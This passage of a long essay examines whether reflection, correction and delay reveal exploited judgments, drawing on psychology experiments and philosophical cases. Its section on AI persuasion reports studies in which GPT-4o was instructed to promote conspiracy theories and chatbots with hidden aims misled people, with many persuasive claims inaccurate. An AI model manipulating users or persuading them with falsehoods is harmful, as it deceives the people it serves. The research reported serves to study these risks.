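Besides reinforcing opinions through what people already believe, reflection can change an opinion without any new information. In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser studied this effect, which he called self-generated attitude change. In one experiment, participants learned about a likable or an unlikable partner and then either thought about that person or did a distracting task. Those who thought about their partner liked the likable one more, and the unlikable one less, than those who were distracted. Tesser proposed that as people think, they bring to mind more details that fit their first impression and reinterpret those that don't.

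If this happened to the woman who watched the video, she might favor prison terms more strongly after a week of going over it alone than she did that night. She would probably feel that she had thought the matter through.

Giving reasons can also distort a judgment. In 1993, Timothy Wilson, one of the psychologists who described mental contamination, and his colleagues reported an experiment in which students chose a poster to take home. Some first had to explain why they liked or disliked each poster. They were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson's explanation was that people adjusted their preferences to match the reasons they could state, and that it is easier to explain what is funny about a picture of a cat than what is beautiful about a Monet.

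Choosing a poster is a minor matter, but this is one of the few experiments about a preference with no correct answer. People who chose more deliberately liked their posters less after living with them, which is awkward for anyone who equates reflection with giving reasons.

An even more direct problem comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice for another. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their views on political issues, then showed them some of their answers again, having secretly reversed a number of them. One group only had to confirm the answers, while the other also had to explain them. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When members of the second group did not correct one, they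 gave reasons for an opinion they had never expressed, which psychologists call confabulation.

Participants rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterward. Both groups had shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. Strandberg's 2020 dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, describes several such studies conducted close to real elections. Strandberg, too, concludes that confabulated reasoning was an important part of how the attitudes changed.

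These experiments are unusually useful for assessing the endorsement test because the experimenters knew what each participant had answered a few minutes earlier, even though the political issues themselves had no ground truth. People who defended the altered answer and still held it a week later look like false passes, and asking them for reasons made the problem worse.

Many participants who fail to notice such a reversal may well have had no firm opinion to begin with, and the right verdict for them would then be "no stable answer". But a researcher who interviewed them only after the switch would hear a clear opinion with reasons, and could not tell that it was unstable. To avoid this, researchers can record people's views before the exposure, or ask them for the best case on each side before asking them to defend an answer.

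### Conversations with AI systems

A person thinking alone can reason only from what she already knows or can think to look up, but a conversation can supply a fact she is missing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an older AI model, argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered two months later.

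That is a large and durable effect on people whom many researchers had thought almost impossible to persuade. It counts against the view that such believers reason only to defend themselves. Still, a 20 percent reduction left most participants believing their theory to some degree. The experiment also provides little evidence of how much they would have corrected their beliefs on their own, because the model contributed most of the counterarguments.

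A model can just as easily argue for a falsehood. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) found that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it, depending on its instructions. The participants had been unsure about the theory they discussed. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The earlier experiment on chatbots with hidden aims also suggests that a model can mislead people.

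People in all of these conversations had time to think and could ask questions, so those conditions alone are not enough to protect people. Much depended on whether the model's claims were true. A conversation with an AI system can be part of suitable reflection only if someone has reason to trust the information in it, and a person with a mistaken belief often can't judge well whether that information is trustworthy.

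### From headlines to prison terms

Most of this evidence concerns factual claims, for which researchers can count errors. Applying it to values is an inference, but a fairly reasonable one where a value judgment depends on a snap reaction. The woman may have answered a question about burglars while the victim's face was still on the screen, without thinking of her other beliefs, such as that punishments should fit the crime or that judges should be able to show mercy. A quiet hour would let her consider these, much as the participants who reread a headline could use what they knew about politics. It would probably help if nobody had asked her to announce or defend an opinion first.

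The inference is weaker if the video has changed how much those convictions matter to her, because she would then be judging the video by standards it had altered. The experiments on posters and altered survey answers come closest to her situation, and in both a kind of reflection made things worse. However, those participants had to justify an answer rather than look for objections to it.

Researchers could test her kind of case directly. They would randomly assign people to watch the video or not, and measure how far apart the two groups were in their support for mandatory prison terms. They would then have half of each group reflect for a month in some specified way, while the other half went about their lives. If D is the gap at the start and D′ is the gap among those who reflected, the share of the effect that has gone is

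1 − D′/D.

If the gap fell from 20 points to 5, three-quarters of the effect would have disappeared. If it rose to 26 points, the result would be −0.3, meaning the video's effect had grown. The people who did not reflect are needed for comparison because opinions also fade as people forget what they saw. If their gap had also shrunk to 5 points, the month of reflection would have made no difference.

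Even then, the experiment would show only how durable the influence was. Someone would still have to decide how much of the remaining 5 points was legitimate.

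## Persuasion that survives correction or grows with time

A month of reflection includes both time and correct information. Each is a weak idealization by itself, though people often treat it as enough. Laws that let customers cancel a purchase within a few days rely mostly on time, and fact-checkers rely on corrections. But people often keep an impression after accepting that the evidence for it was false, and some messages persuade them more after a few weeks than on the first day.

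### Impressions that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, but they had chosen the result at random before she began. They then explained this to her in full. Participants understood and accepted the explanation, but those told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had failed.

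In the second experiment, observers watched both the task and the explanation, and their impressions of the participant also survived, even though the score contained no information. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. It probably happens because people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student who thinks she has done well may remember that friends confide in her, and she still has that memory after she learns that the score was random.

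The explanation worked better when the experimenters also described perseverance and how it comes about. This was generally enough to eliminate participants' false impressions of themselves.

### The warehouse fire

Corrections of news reports have a similar problem. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, had 61 students read a series of 13 short messages about a fire, adapted from an earlier experiment. For the students who received a correction, the story went as follows:

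1. A fire breaks out in a stationery warehouse, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet.
2. The fifth message says that the closet reportedly held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders.
3. Later messages mention oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes.
4. The eleventh message says that the closet had in fact been empty.

The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who had read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that fit the story of carelessly stored paint and gas. Those who had read the same story without the correction gave 3.88, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet 80 percent of the corrected group remembered the correction. When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13 percent of all the students in the experiment named the paint and gas, so an experimenter who asked only that question would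 have missed most of the influence.

This is the continued influence effect, which has two main explanations. One is that readers build a mental model of how the fire happened, and without the paint and gas, nothing in the model accounts for the explosions, so they fall back on a cause they know to be false. The other is that the claim and its retraction both remain in memory, but readers asked about the explosions recall the claim more easily than the retraction.

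Johnson and Seifert found some support for the first explanation. A third group read that the closet had been empty all along, and that a store across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered what the store sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 relevant answers. Remembering the paint and gas was therefore not enough, and it mattered that these items could explain the fire.

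Retrieval seems to matter more over longer periods. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports that people update their beliefs extremely well right after a correction but rarely sustain the change, and that failures of memory predict who returns to the old belief. The two explanations are compatible. A reader might rely on the paint within minutes because she knows of no other cause for the explosions, and rely on it more a month later because she has forgotten the retraction.

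If a gap in the story is part of the problem, filling it should help. In a second experiment with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert gave one group the correction and a new message saying that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums.

| What students read | Answers that fit the paint-and-gas story | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 3.47 |
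| Correction only | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson, with no mention of paint or gas in the closet | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The bare correction had almost no effect. Students who were given an alternative cause gave an overall account of the fire close to that of people who had never heard about the paint, but they still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as the uncorrected group did.

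The warehouse story may be unusually hard to correct. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation had only a small average effect after correction, with a correlation of −0.05 that barely reached statistical significance. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fit the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well if that source had been credible, if people had seen the claim several times before the correction, or if the correction came late.

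A person exposed to real propaganda will often face several of these obstacles at once. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had a much weaker effect on real-world misinformation (a correlation of 0.14) than on claims invented for an experiment (0.48). Researchers still disagree about whether corrections of science misinformation work on average. In December 2025, Chan and Albarracín answered critics of their meta-analysis of experiments on belief perseverance, continued influence and debunking in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

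### When the belief goes and the attitude stays

Suppose a newspaper reports that a mayor took a bribe, then corrects the story an hour later to say that it was the mayor of another town. A voter who reads both versions may still like her mayor less than she did before the first story, even though she will say that he took no bribe.

*Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information continued to affect attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls the remaining effects belief echoes and thinks they can arise in two ways. A voter's dislike may be an automatic reaction that the correction doesn't undo. Or she may reason that a politician who attracts one accusation has probably done something else wrong. This inference isn't absurd, but it lets a liar benefit from an accusation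 he expects to be refuted.

van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, propose a related explanation, based on the further conclusions that people spontaneously draw from a false claim. On reading about the bribe, the voter also concludes that the mayor is greedy. The correction says nothing about greed, so she has no particular reason to reconsider it.

In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues used mock social media posts about fictional politicians and found that accusations still affected people's impressions after being corrected. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) report mixed evidence on impressions of people in *Did he or didn't he?*

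Belief echoes are a bigger problem for the endorsement test than continued influence is. In the warehouse experiment, a patient questioner could find the false belief still affecting people's reasoning, but the voter no longer has a false belief about the bribe, and there is no correct degree to which she should like the mayor. If we asked whether she endorses her opinion of him, she would probably say yes and cite something else, such as the state of the roads. We can detect the echo only by comparing people like her with similar people who never read the accusation, so the two-path comparison suits this case well.

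### Messages that persuade more after a delay

Belief echoes are what remains of an influence after a correction, but occasionally an influence grows over time. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after they watched an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks. Hovland called this the sleeper effect. He initially suggested that people discount a message from a source they distrust, then forget where the message came from.

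In later laboratory experiments, he attributed messages to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources persuaded people more at first, but their effect faded, while the effect of the untrustworthy ones stayed level or rose slightly. Participants could still remember the untrustworthy sources, so Hovland and Walter Weiss proposed in 1951 that people remember the source but gradually stop connecting it with the message.

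In the 1980s, Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and their colleagues ran 17 experiments that varied when people learned of a reason to doubt a message, which psychologists call a discounting cue. The sleeper effect appeared mostly when the cue came after the message. Their explanation, called differential decay, is that the cue acts like a second message pushing in the opposite direction, and its effect fades faster than that of the first.

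Suppose, for example, that the campaign video about a burglary victim would by itself raise a viewer's support for mandatory prison terms by 20 points. Right after watching it, she learns that a company that runs private prisons paid for it, which lowers her support by 18 points. If the video's effect shrinks by 10 percent a week and the cue's effect halves every week, the net effect after t weeks is

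20 × 0.9ᵗ − 18 × 0.5ᵗ.

| Weeks after the video | Effect of the video | Effect of the cue | Net change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | −18.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 18.0 | −9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 14.6 | −2.3 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 8.5 |
| 22 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

On the night she watched the video, she would have said, correctly, that it had hardly changed her view. Three weeks later, it has shifted her view by 12 points, though nothing new has happened in between. She may think she has simply come to agree with the idea.

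Real sleeper effects are smaller and less dependable than this. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, analyzed 72 data sets. Agreement with messages that carried a discounting cue rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over time, but it rose just as much among people who had received no message. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by about 0.21. So distrusted messages kept their influence better than trusted ones, but in general they did not become more persuasive.

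Persuasion did increase when the cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the arguments, for example because they had read the message more than once or cared about the topic. Under these conditions, it rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, significantly more than it did without a message. The gain also tended to be larger in experiments where fewer people remembered the cue.

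These conditions suggest that careful attention may not protect people. A careful reader absorbs the arguments well and so still remembers them after the cue has faded. The sleeper effect was also clearer when the cue was a note saying that the message was false than when it was an untrustworthy source, though this may be partly because the notes always came last. A newspaper that prints a false story and adds a correction at the bottom follows much the same order.

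### How long persuasion by AI lasts

Early evidence suggested that persuasion by conversational AI faded quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a test of spoken conversations and audio clips on more than 3,800 Americans. The effect of the AI conversations on political opinions was only 0.8 percent a week later.

Later experiments with written conversations found effects that lasted much longer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study published in *Science*, had British adults discuss political issues with AI models, and questioned some of those who had talked with GPT-4o again after a month. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chatbot argued about presidential candidates for around six minutes. NoypiGeeks gives the share of the effect that was left a month later.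 (It also says that half of the effect remained in the British study, which is more than the paper itself reports, so its American figure may be too high as well.)

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study compared several AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, then asked 2,782 of their conversation partners for their opinions again.

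| Persuader and topic | Immediate effect | Delay | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues | About 10 points | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Chatbot on American presidential candidates | Nearly 4 points | 1 month | About a third |
| Several AI models on British policies | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points (14%) |
| Human persuaders on the same policies | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 points (5%), indistinguishable from zero |

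Most of the effect therefore disappears within months, although two points is a fair amount to remain after a single conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. Changes in behavior may be less durable than changes in opinion. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more of a one-pound bonus to charity, but the persuasion had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

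Other results vary more. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a thesis on conversations with the older GPT-3.5, found that most attitude changes lasted a week, but only narrative arguments still had an effect after seven weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen those views failed.

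The result closest to a sleeper effect concerns moral judgments. Intelligibberish's *A Chatbot Changed People's Morals in One Conversation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a persuasive chatbot and others with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot's effects ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations at first, and from 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. These effects are very large, but the experiment was small and needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it. If the effects hold up, this influence would have been harder to undo after two weeks than at first.

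### Why a lasting effect can be good or bad

How long a change of mind lasts doesn't reliably show whether a good argument or an exploit produced it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a man that a bus scheme costs half of what he thought, and he comes to support it. If his support has gone a month later, he has probably just forgotten the figure. A lasting effect can also be welcome, as it mostly was when AI corrected conspiracy beliefs and the change held for two months.

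In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but only 62 percent of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product, since telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Still, if people can't tell true claims from false ones during the conversation, there is no obvious reason why only the true ones should stay with them.

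In the earlier formula for the share of rejected influences that are exploits, bc / (bc + (1 − b)f), b is the share of all influences that are exploits, and c and f are the rates at which exploits and legitimate influences are rejected. If waiting alone overturns both at the same rate, c equals f and the formula reduces to b. Knowing that someone abandoned a judgment after a month would then not help us tell whether an exploit produced it. For rejection to be evidence of an exploit, reflection has to make c larger than f, which requires something that affects exploits and good arguments differently, such as a check of the facts.

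Asking people to recall the argument that convinced them may not test whether their judgment was exploited. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, people with a vivid memory of the conversation had changed their attitudes more, but accurate memory of the argument made no difference.

### Choosing a delay and deciding what to tell people

In the prison company example, a month, which is a natural delay to choose, would end close to the peak of the video's net influence. Waiting half a year would avoid that peak, but by then people may have forgotten the good arguments too. There is probably no single best delay, so it is safer to ask for the verdict several times. A judgment that grows stronger after a warning or correction, without any new evidence, is suspect, because a reason for doubt doesn't become weaker just because someone has stopped thinking about it.

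People should also hear the reason for doubt again just before they give their verdict. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tried this in 1953 by reminding some participants of an untrustworthy source before measuring their opinions a second time. Kumkale and Albarracín calculate that persuasion fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those who received the reminder and rose by 0.11 among those who did not. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but the pattern fits differential decay. The reminder should not replace a prompt correction, since corrections work less well after a delay.

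People need to know which claim was false and, if anyone knows, what was true instead. It would also help to warn them that impressions formed from a false claim tend to last even after they learn it was false. This goes further than disclosing how somebody produced a message, because it also covers the conclusions the person has since drawn from it.

The woman who watched the campaign video is a harder case. Nothing in it was false, but she may have concluded that most burglaries are like the one she saw. Telling her that the case was unusual would be a bare correction. An account of what usually happens in a burglary, and to the people convicted of it, would give her something to replace that belief with. But the account would have to be accurate. The students who read about gasoline-soaked rags gave an average of 4.00 answers that fit arson, compared with 1.33 among those who received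 only the correction, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have given fewer if the report of the rags had been made up.

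## Which moment of a person's life decides

Asking someone for a verdict several times helps only if we know what to do when the answers differ. Suppose the woman who watched the campaign video about a burglary victim favors mandatory prison terms that night and opposes them a month later. A year after that, a burglar breaks into her own house, and that evening she favors them again. We can't tell whether the video exploited her judgment just by asking whether she would reject the opinion, because her answer depends on when we ask. We also have to name a time-slice, meaning the person with the preferences and beliefs she has at one moment. P in the notation V(P, x, e, I) should therefore be Pₜ.

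The continuation version of the test uses the person's judgment after the exposure, and the review version uses their judgment before it. But people also change for reasons unrelated to the exposure, sometimes within an hour. Psychologists call a state hot if it involves strong desire, fear, anger, pain or other visceral arousal, and cold if it doesn't.

### Choosing for a hungrier self

People in one state are often bad at predicting what they will want in another, which psychologists call a hot-cold empathy gap. To measure it, Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose fruit or a less healthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps, to be delivered a week later. They chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and they knew at which of those times the snack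 would arrive. When the experimenters brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again.

| When choosing in advance | When the snack would arrive | Unhealthy choices in advance | Unhealthy choices on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 42% | 82% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% | 70% |

(The last column follows from the reported rates of switching. The paper's table implies 44 percent where the difference reported in its text implies 42.)

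When people chose a snack to eat in a week, their expected hunger affected their choice, but so did their current hunger, which had no bearing on what they would want by then. Being hungry when they chose raised the share who picked an unhealthy snack by 16 to 22 percentage points.

A larger change came when the snacks arrived. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. An empathy gap can't explain all of this, because people who were equally hungry on both occasions also switched. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure.

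In their example, fruit is worth 25 points in the period when a person eats it and 200 points in the next, through better health. Chocolate is worth 100 points in each. Suppose people count everything that isn't immediate at half its value. Someone about to eat will prefer chocolate, because 100 + 50 = 150 is more than 25 + 100 = 125. A week earlier, when everything counts half, the same person prefers fruit, by 112.5 to 100. Her preference changes even though she has learned nothing new and made no mistake in arithmetic.

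The experimenters relied on the time of day and did not make anyone go without food, but later work supports parts of the result. *The Hungry Lens* (March and Gluth, 2025) found that hungry people gave more weight to taste and less to health. It tested 70 adults, each once hungry and once fed (University of Hamburg, 2025). *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) studied two home grocery delivery programs and found substantial conflict between what people ordered in advance and what they chose on the spot. Neither study repeated the comparison between present and future hunger.

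Sexual arousal seems to have similar effects. In an experiment reported in *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006), 35 male students at Berkeley answered questions about sex on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). Of these, 24 answered both when calm and when aroused, at least a day apart.

| Question | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history is unknown? | 88 | 69 |
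| Use a condom even if she might change her mind while you fetch it? | 86 | 60 |
| Keep trying to have sex after a date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Can a woman still get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |

When aroused, the students knew as much about pregnancy as when calm, but were less willing to act on that knowledge. Cases like this make the endorsement test necessary, because a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Twelve of the students answered while calm, then while aroused, then while calm again, and their two sets of calm answers were statistically indistinguishable. Having recently been aroused apparently didn't help them anticipate how arousal would affect them.

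The sample was small and all male, and the students described what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused answers predict behavior better, but they could not check. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that tried to replicate the experiment with 91 men and women, found a weaker effect of arousal. Some other experiments found no clear effect, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

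### The case for the cold self

Most people at first think a person's calm judgment should decide. Laws that give customers a few days to cancel a purchase are based on this idea, and so is the advice to sleep on an angry letter.

The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*, and the political theorist Jon Elster made it famous in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore any later order to release him. Elster used the story to explain precommitment, in which a person acts now to limit what they can do later.

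As Read and van Leeuwen point out, Ulysses has no empathy gap. He predicts exactly what he will want and denies that it should count. He has good reason to deny it, because the hot state is short and has a cold state on either side. He approves of the ropes before he hears the Sirens and after he has sailed safely past them, and objects only while he is listening. If he got his way then, he would die and have no chance to reconsider.

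The economist Thomas Schelling discussed less clear-cut cases as problems of self-command. In a 1984 article he described women who ask their obstetricians to withhold anesthesia during delivery. Some also want the gas mask kept out of reach because they know they would otherwise use it. If such a patient begs for the gas during labor, the doctor has two sincere requests from the same woman. Schelling doubted that outsiders can always tell which to honor.

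Psychiatric advance directives raise the same question in hospitals. A person with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that doctors should admit and treat her during a manic episode even if she refuses at the time. In 2021 Tania Gergel and colleagues reported that most of the people with bipolar disorder they surveyed in Britain supported such documents, commonly because they knew that illness distorted their thinking. Many had been through several episodes, so they were judging a state they knew from experience. The case for following a directive also rests on more than the writer's calm when she wrote it, because mania, unlike hunger for a chocolate bar, can impair a person's ability to understand the consequences of a choice such as emptying her bank account.

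Someone still has to decide when the episode has begun. A patient who refuses a drug may be manic, or may have noticed a side effect that she didn't foresee when she wrote the document.

### When the calm judgment is the mistaken one

People in a cold state also make mistakes, mainly about what hot states are like. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had not put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. According to Ariely and Loewenstein, people addicted to heroin who had just received a maintenance dose valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as highly as those who were still waiting for theirs. A woman who has never given birth may likewise refuse anesthesia because she can't imagine the pain. If so, her request for it during labor is better informed than her earlier refusal.

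A cold self can also cause harm by being too confident. Ariely and Loewenstein describe a teenager who is sure he will "just say no", so he doesn't bring a condom on a date.

Strong feeling sometimes draws attention to things that calm people overlook. Fear makes a hiker notice how close she is to the edge. On the evening after her own burglary, the woman knows what it is like to find a stranger's footprints in her bedroom. She could only imagine this when she changed her mind after a month. The makers of the video could argue that calm voters always underrate how bad this is. They would have a point, but she learns nothing similar that evening about spending ten years in prison, so she is better informed about only one side. It would be reasonable to ask for her verdict in both states and find out what she notices in each that she misses in the other.

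The economist Robert Sugden has a more basic objection to looking for the real preference behind the mistakes. In 2016 he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux criticized economists who treat a person as an "inner rational agent" surrounded by a faulty psychology. Those economists think that removing the effects of inattention and weak will should reveal what the person really wants.

A man in a cafeteria might take cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. Even if he reasoned perfectly and knew every fact about nutrition, the cake might still tempt him more when it was at the front. He would be making no error of logic, and he couldn't work out by logic alone how much pleasure to give up for his health. He may have no single, consistent underlying preference to recover.

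The endorsement test can survive this objection, because it requires only the person's verdict at a specified time and allows for "no stable answer". But its defenders can no longer call the cold self the true one. They need another reason to side with it, such as that mania impairs understanding, or that Ulysses approves of the ropes both before and after he hears the Sirens.

### Whether people ask for the right restrictions

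One possible reason to favor a person's judgment at one moment over another is that people do so themselves. If a woman agrees to pay a penalty whenever she skips the gym, she seems to think her present judgment should overrule her later one. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this interpretation with 1,248 people in *Who Chooses Commitment?* The contracts offered no financial gain, only a penalty for missing a target. Many people signed up to go more often, and they did exercise more.

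However, about half of those who accepted a contract to visit the gym more also accepted one to visit it less. The two choices can't both express the same considered wish. Carrera and colleagues conclude that demand for the contracts came partly from noise in how people valued them, and partly from wrong beliefs about their self-control. Information that made people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand.

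In the grocery experiments, about half of the shoppers chose to bind themselves to their advance orders when they could. Sadoff and colleagues found that the more inconsistent shoppers were less likely to do so, perhaps because they were less aware of the problem. Whether someone asks for commitment is therefore weak evidence about whether the cold self has authority. Researchers can at least check for noise by offering restrictions in both directions, because someone who accepts both has not yet shown which choice they endorse.

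### Changes that last

Ulysses gets his old mind back once the ship has passed the Sirens, but after a permanent change, a person never returns to a calm state in which they hold their earlier standards.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs away the land in a document he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her never to consent, whatever he says later, because he regards his ideals as essential to who he is. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke it.

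His wife may feel that the man she made the promise to no longer exists and so can't release her from it. Parfit thought this could be a natural view. He held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through memories, intentions, beliefs and character, and that it comes in degrees. A man may be only weakly connected to himself forty years later. This weakens the older man's standing to cancel the young man's plans, but also the young man's right to control the older man's property. Parfit's view makes the conflict more like one between two people, but it doesn't determine who should win.

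In a 2009 paper, Elizabeth Harman examined a kind of reasoning that seems to give too much weight to a person's later judgment. She described deciding whether to go to a movie or work on a paper. She knew she would be glad the next day if she worked, which was a good reason to work. But the same reasoning fails for a teenage girl deciding whether to have a child now or wait until she is older. If she has a child now, she will love that child and be glad she did not wait. Her gladness will be reasonable, but it doesn't show that having a child so young was the better choice.

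Her case differs because her decision creates the attachment from which she later judges it. If she had waited and had a different child, she would be glad of that too, so we can't use her gladness to determine which choice was right. If a boyfriend had pressured her into having the child, her endorsement ten years later would therefore be poor evidence that he had not exploited her judgment. She could still condemn the pressure without regretting that she had her child, much as the man whose sister lied about his lung scan condemned the lie without regretting that he quit smoking.

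An earlier self may also be unable to judge a lasting change. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* begins with an invitation to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and tell you they love their new lives, but they make that judgment as vampires. Paul says such an experience can teach you something you could not have learned any other way, and can also change what you care about most. Becoming a parent often does both. People therefore can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would like it.

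Critics reply that people can rely on statistics and on the reports of others. This works reasonably well for judging whether parents are happier, but less well if the experience makes nearly everyone approve of it. Paul suggests that people could instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A person can answer that for herself beforehand, but if she says yes, we can't tell from her answer whether an advertisement for vampirism exploited her judgment.

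Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* offers a compromise, in which a person takes a weighted average over her past, present and future selves. If self i gives option a the score uᵢ(a) and has the weight wᵢ, the option's overall score is

U(a) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(a), with the weights adding up to 1.

Suppose a reader of the novel that turns altruists into egoists must choose between a job at an aid agency and one at a bank. As an altruist, she scores the aid job 8 and the bank job 2. As an egoist, she would score them 1 and 10. If her altruistic scores get weight w and her egoistic scores get weight 1 − w, the aid job gets 8w + (1 − w) and the bank job gets 2w + 10(1 − w). The aid job scores higher only if w is above 0.6, so with equal weights the bank job scores higher.

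The weights can reflect, for example, how closely connected she feels to each self. But a manipulator can shift the average by strengthening one self's preferences. If the novel made its readers love banking twice as much, raising the egoist's 10 to 20, the altruist would need a weight of more than 0.76 to outweigh the egoist. The calculation also assumes that an 8 from one self means as much as an 8 from the other, which is hard to establish when the two have different values. Averaging seems better suited to planning a life whose changes a person expects and accepts than to deciding whether something exploited her.

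### A directive written before dementia

In the best-known case of conflict between a person's earlier and later selves, the later self can hardly reflect at all. A medical student described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same simple picture again and again, turned the pages of mystery novels in random order, and seemed to be one of the happiest people he had met. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

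Dworkin thought that doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, but she once did, and she still has the critical interests those opinions express. If doctors ignored the document, they would overrule the decision she made during the only period of her life when she could judge the matter.

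The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in 1995, arguing that healthy people know little about what dementia will be like for them and may fear it for the wrong reasons. A competent patient who refuses treatment can learn more and change her mind, but Margo can't revise her document. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. And if doctors followed the document, they would be allowing the death of a patient who enjoys her days.

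Both arguments have some force, but they address different questions. Dworkin gives a good reason not to treat Margo's contentment as a reflective verdict on her document, since she can't understand what she would be rejecting. That doesn't mean doctors can ignore her present interests when deciding what to do. Even if we concluded from the endorsement test that nothing had exploited her judgment when she signed, we would still have to decide whether to give her the antibiotics.

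### A formal model of changing judges

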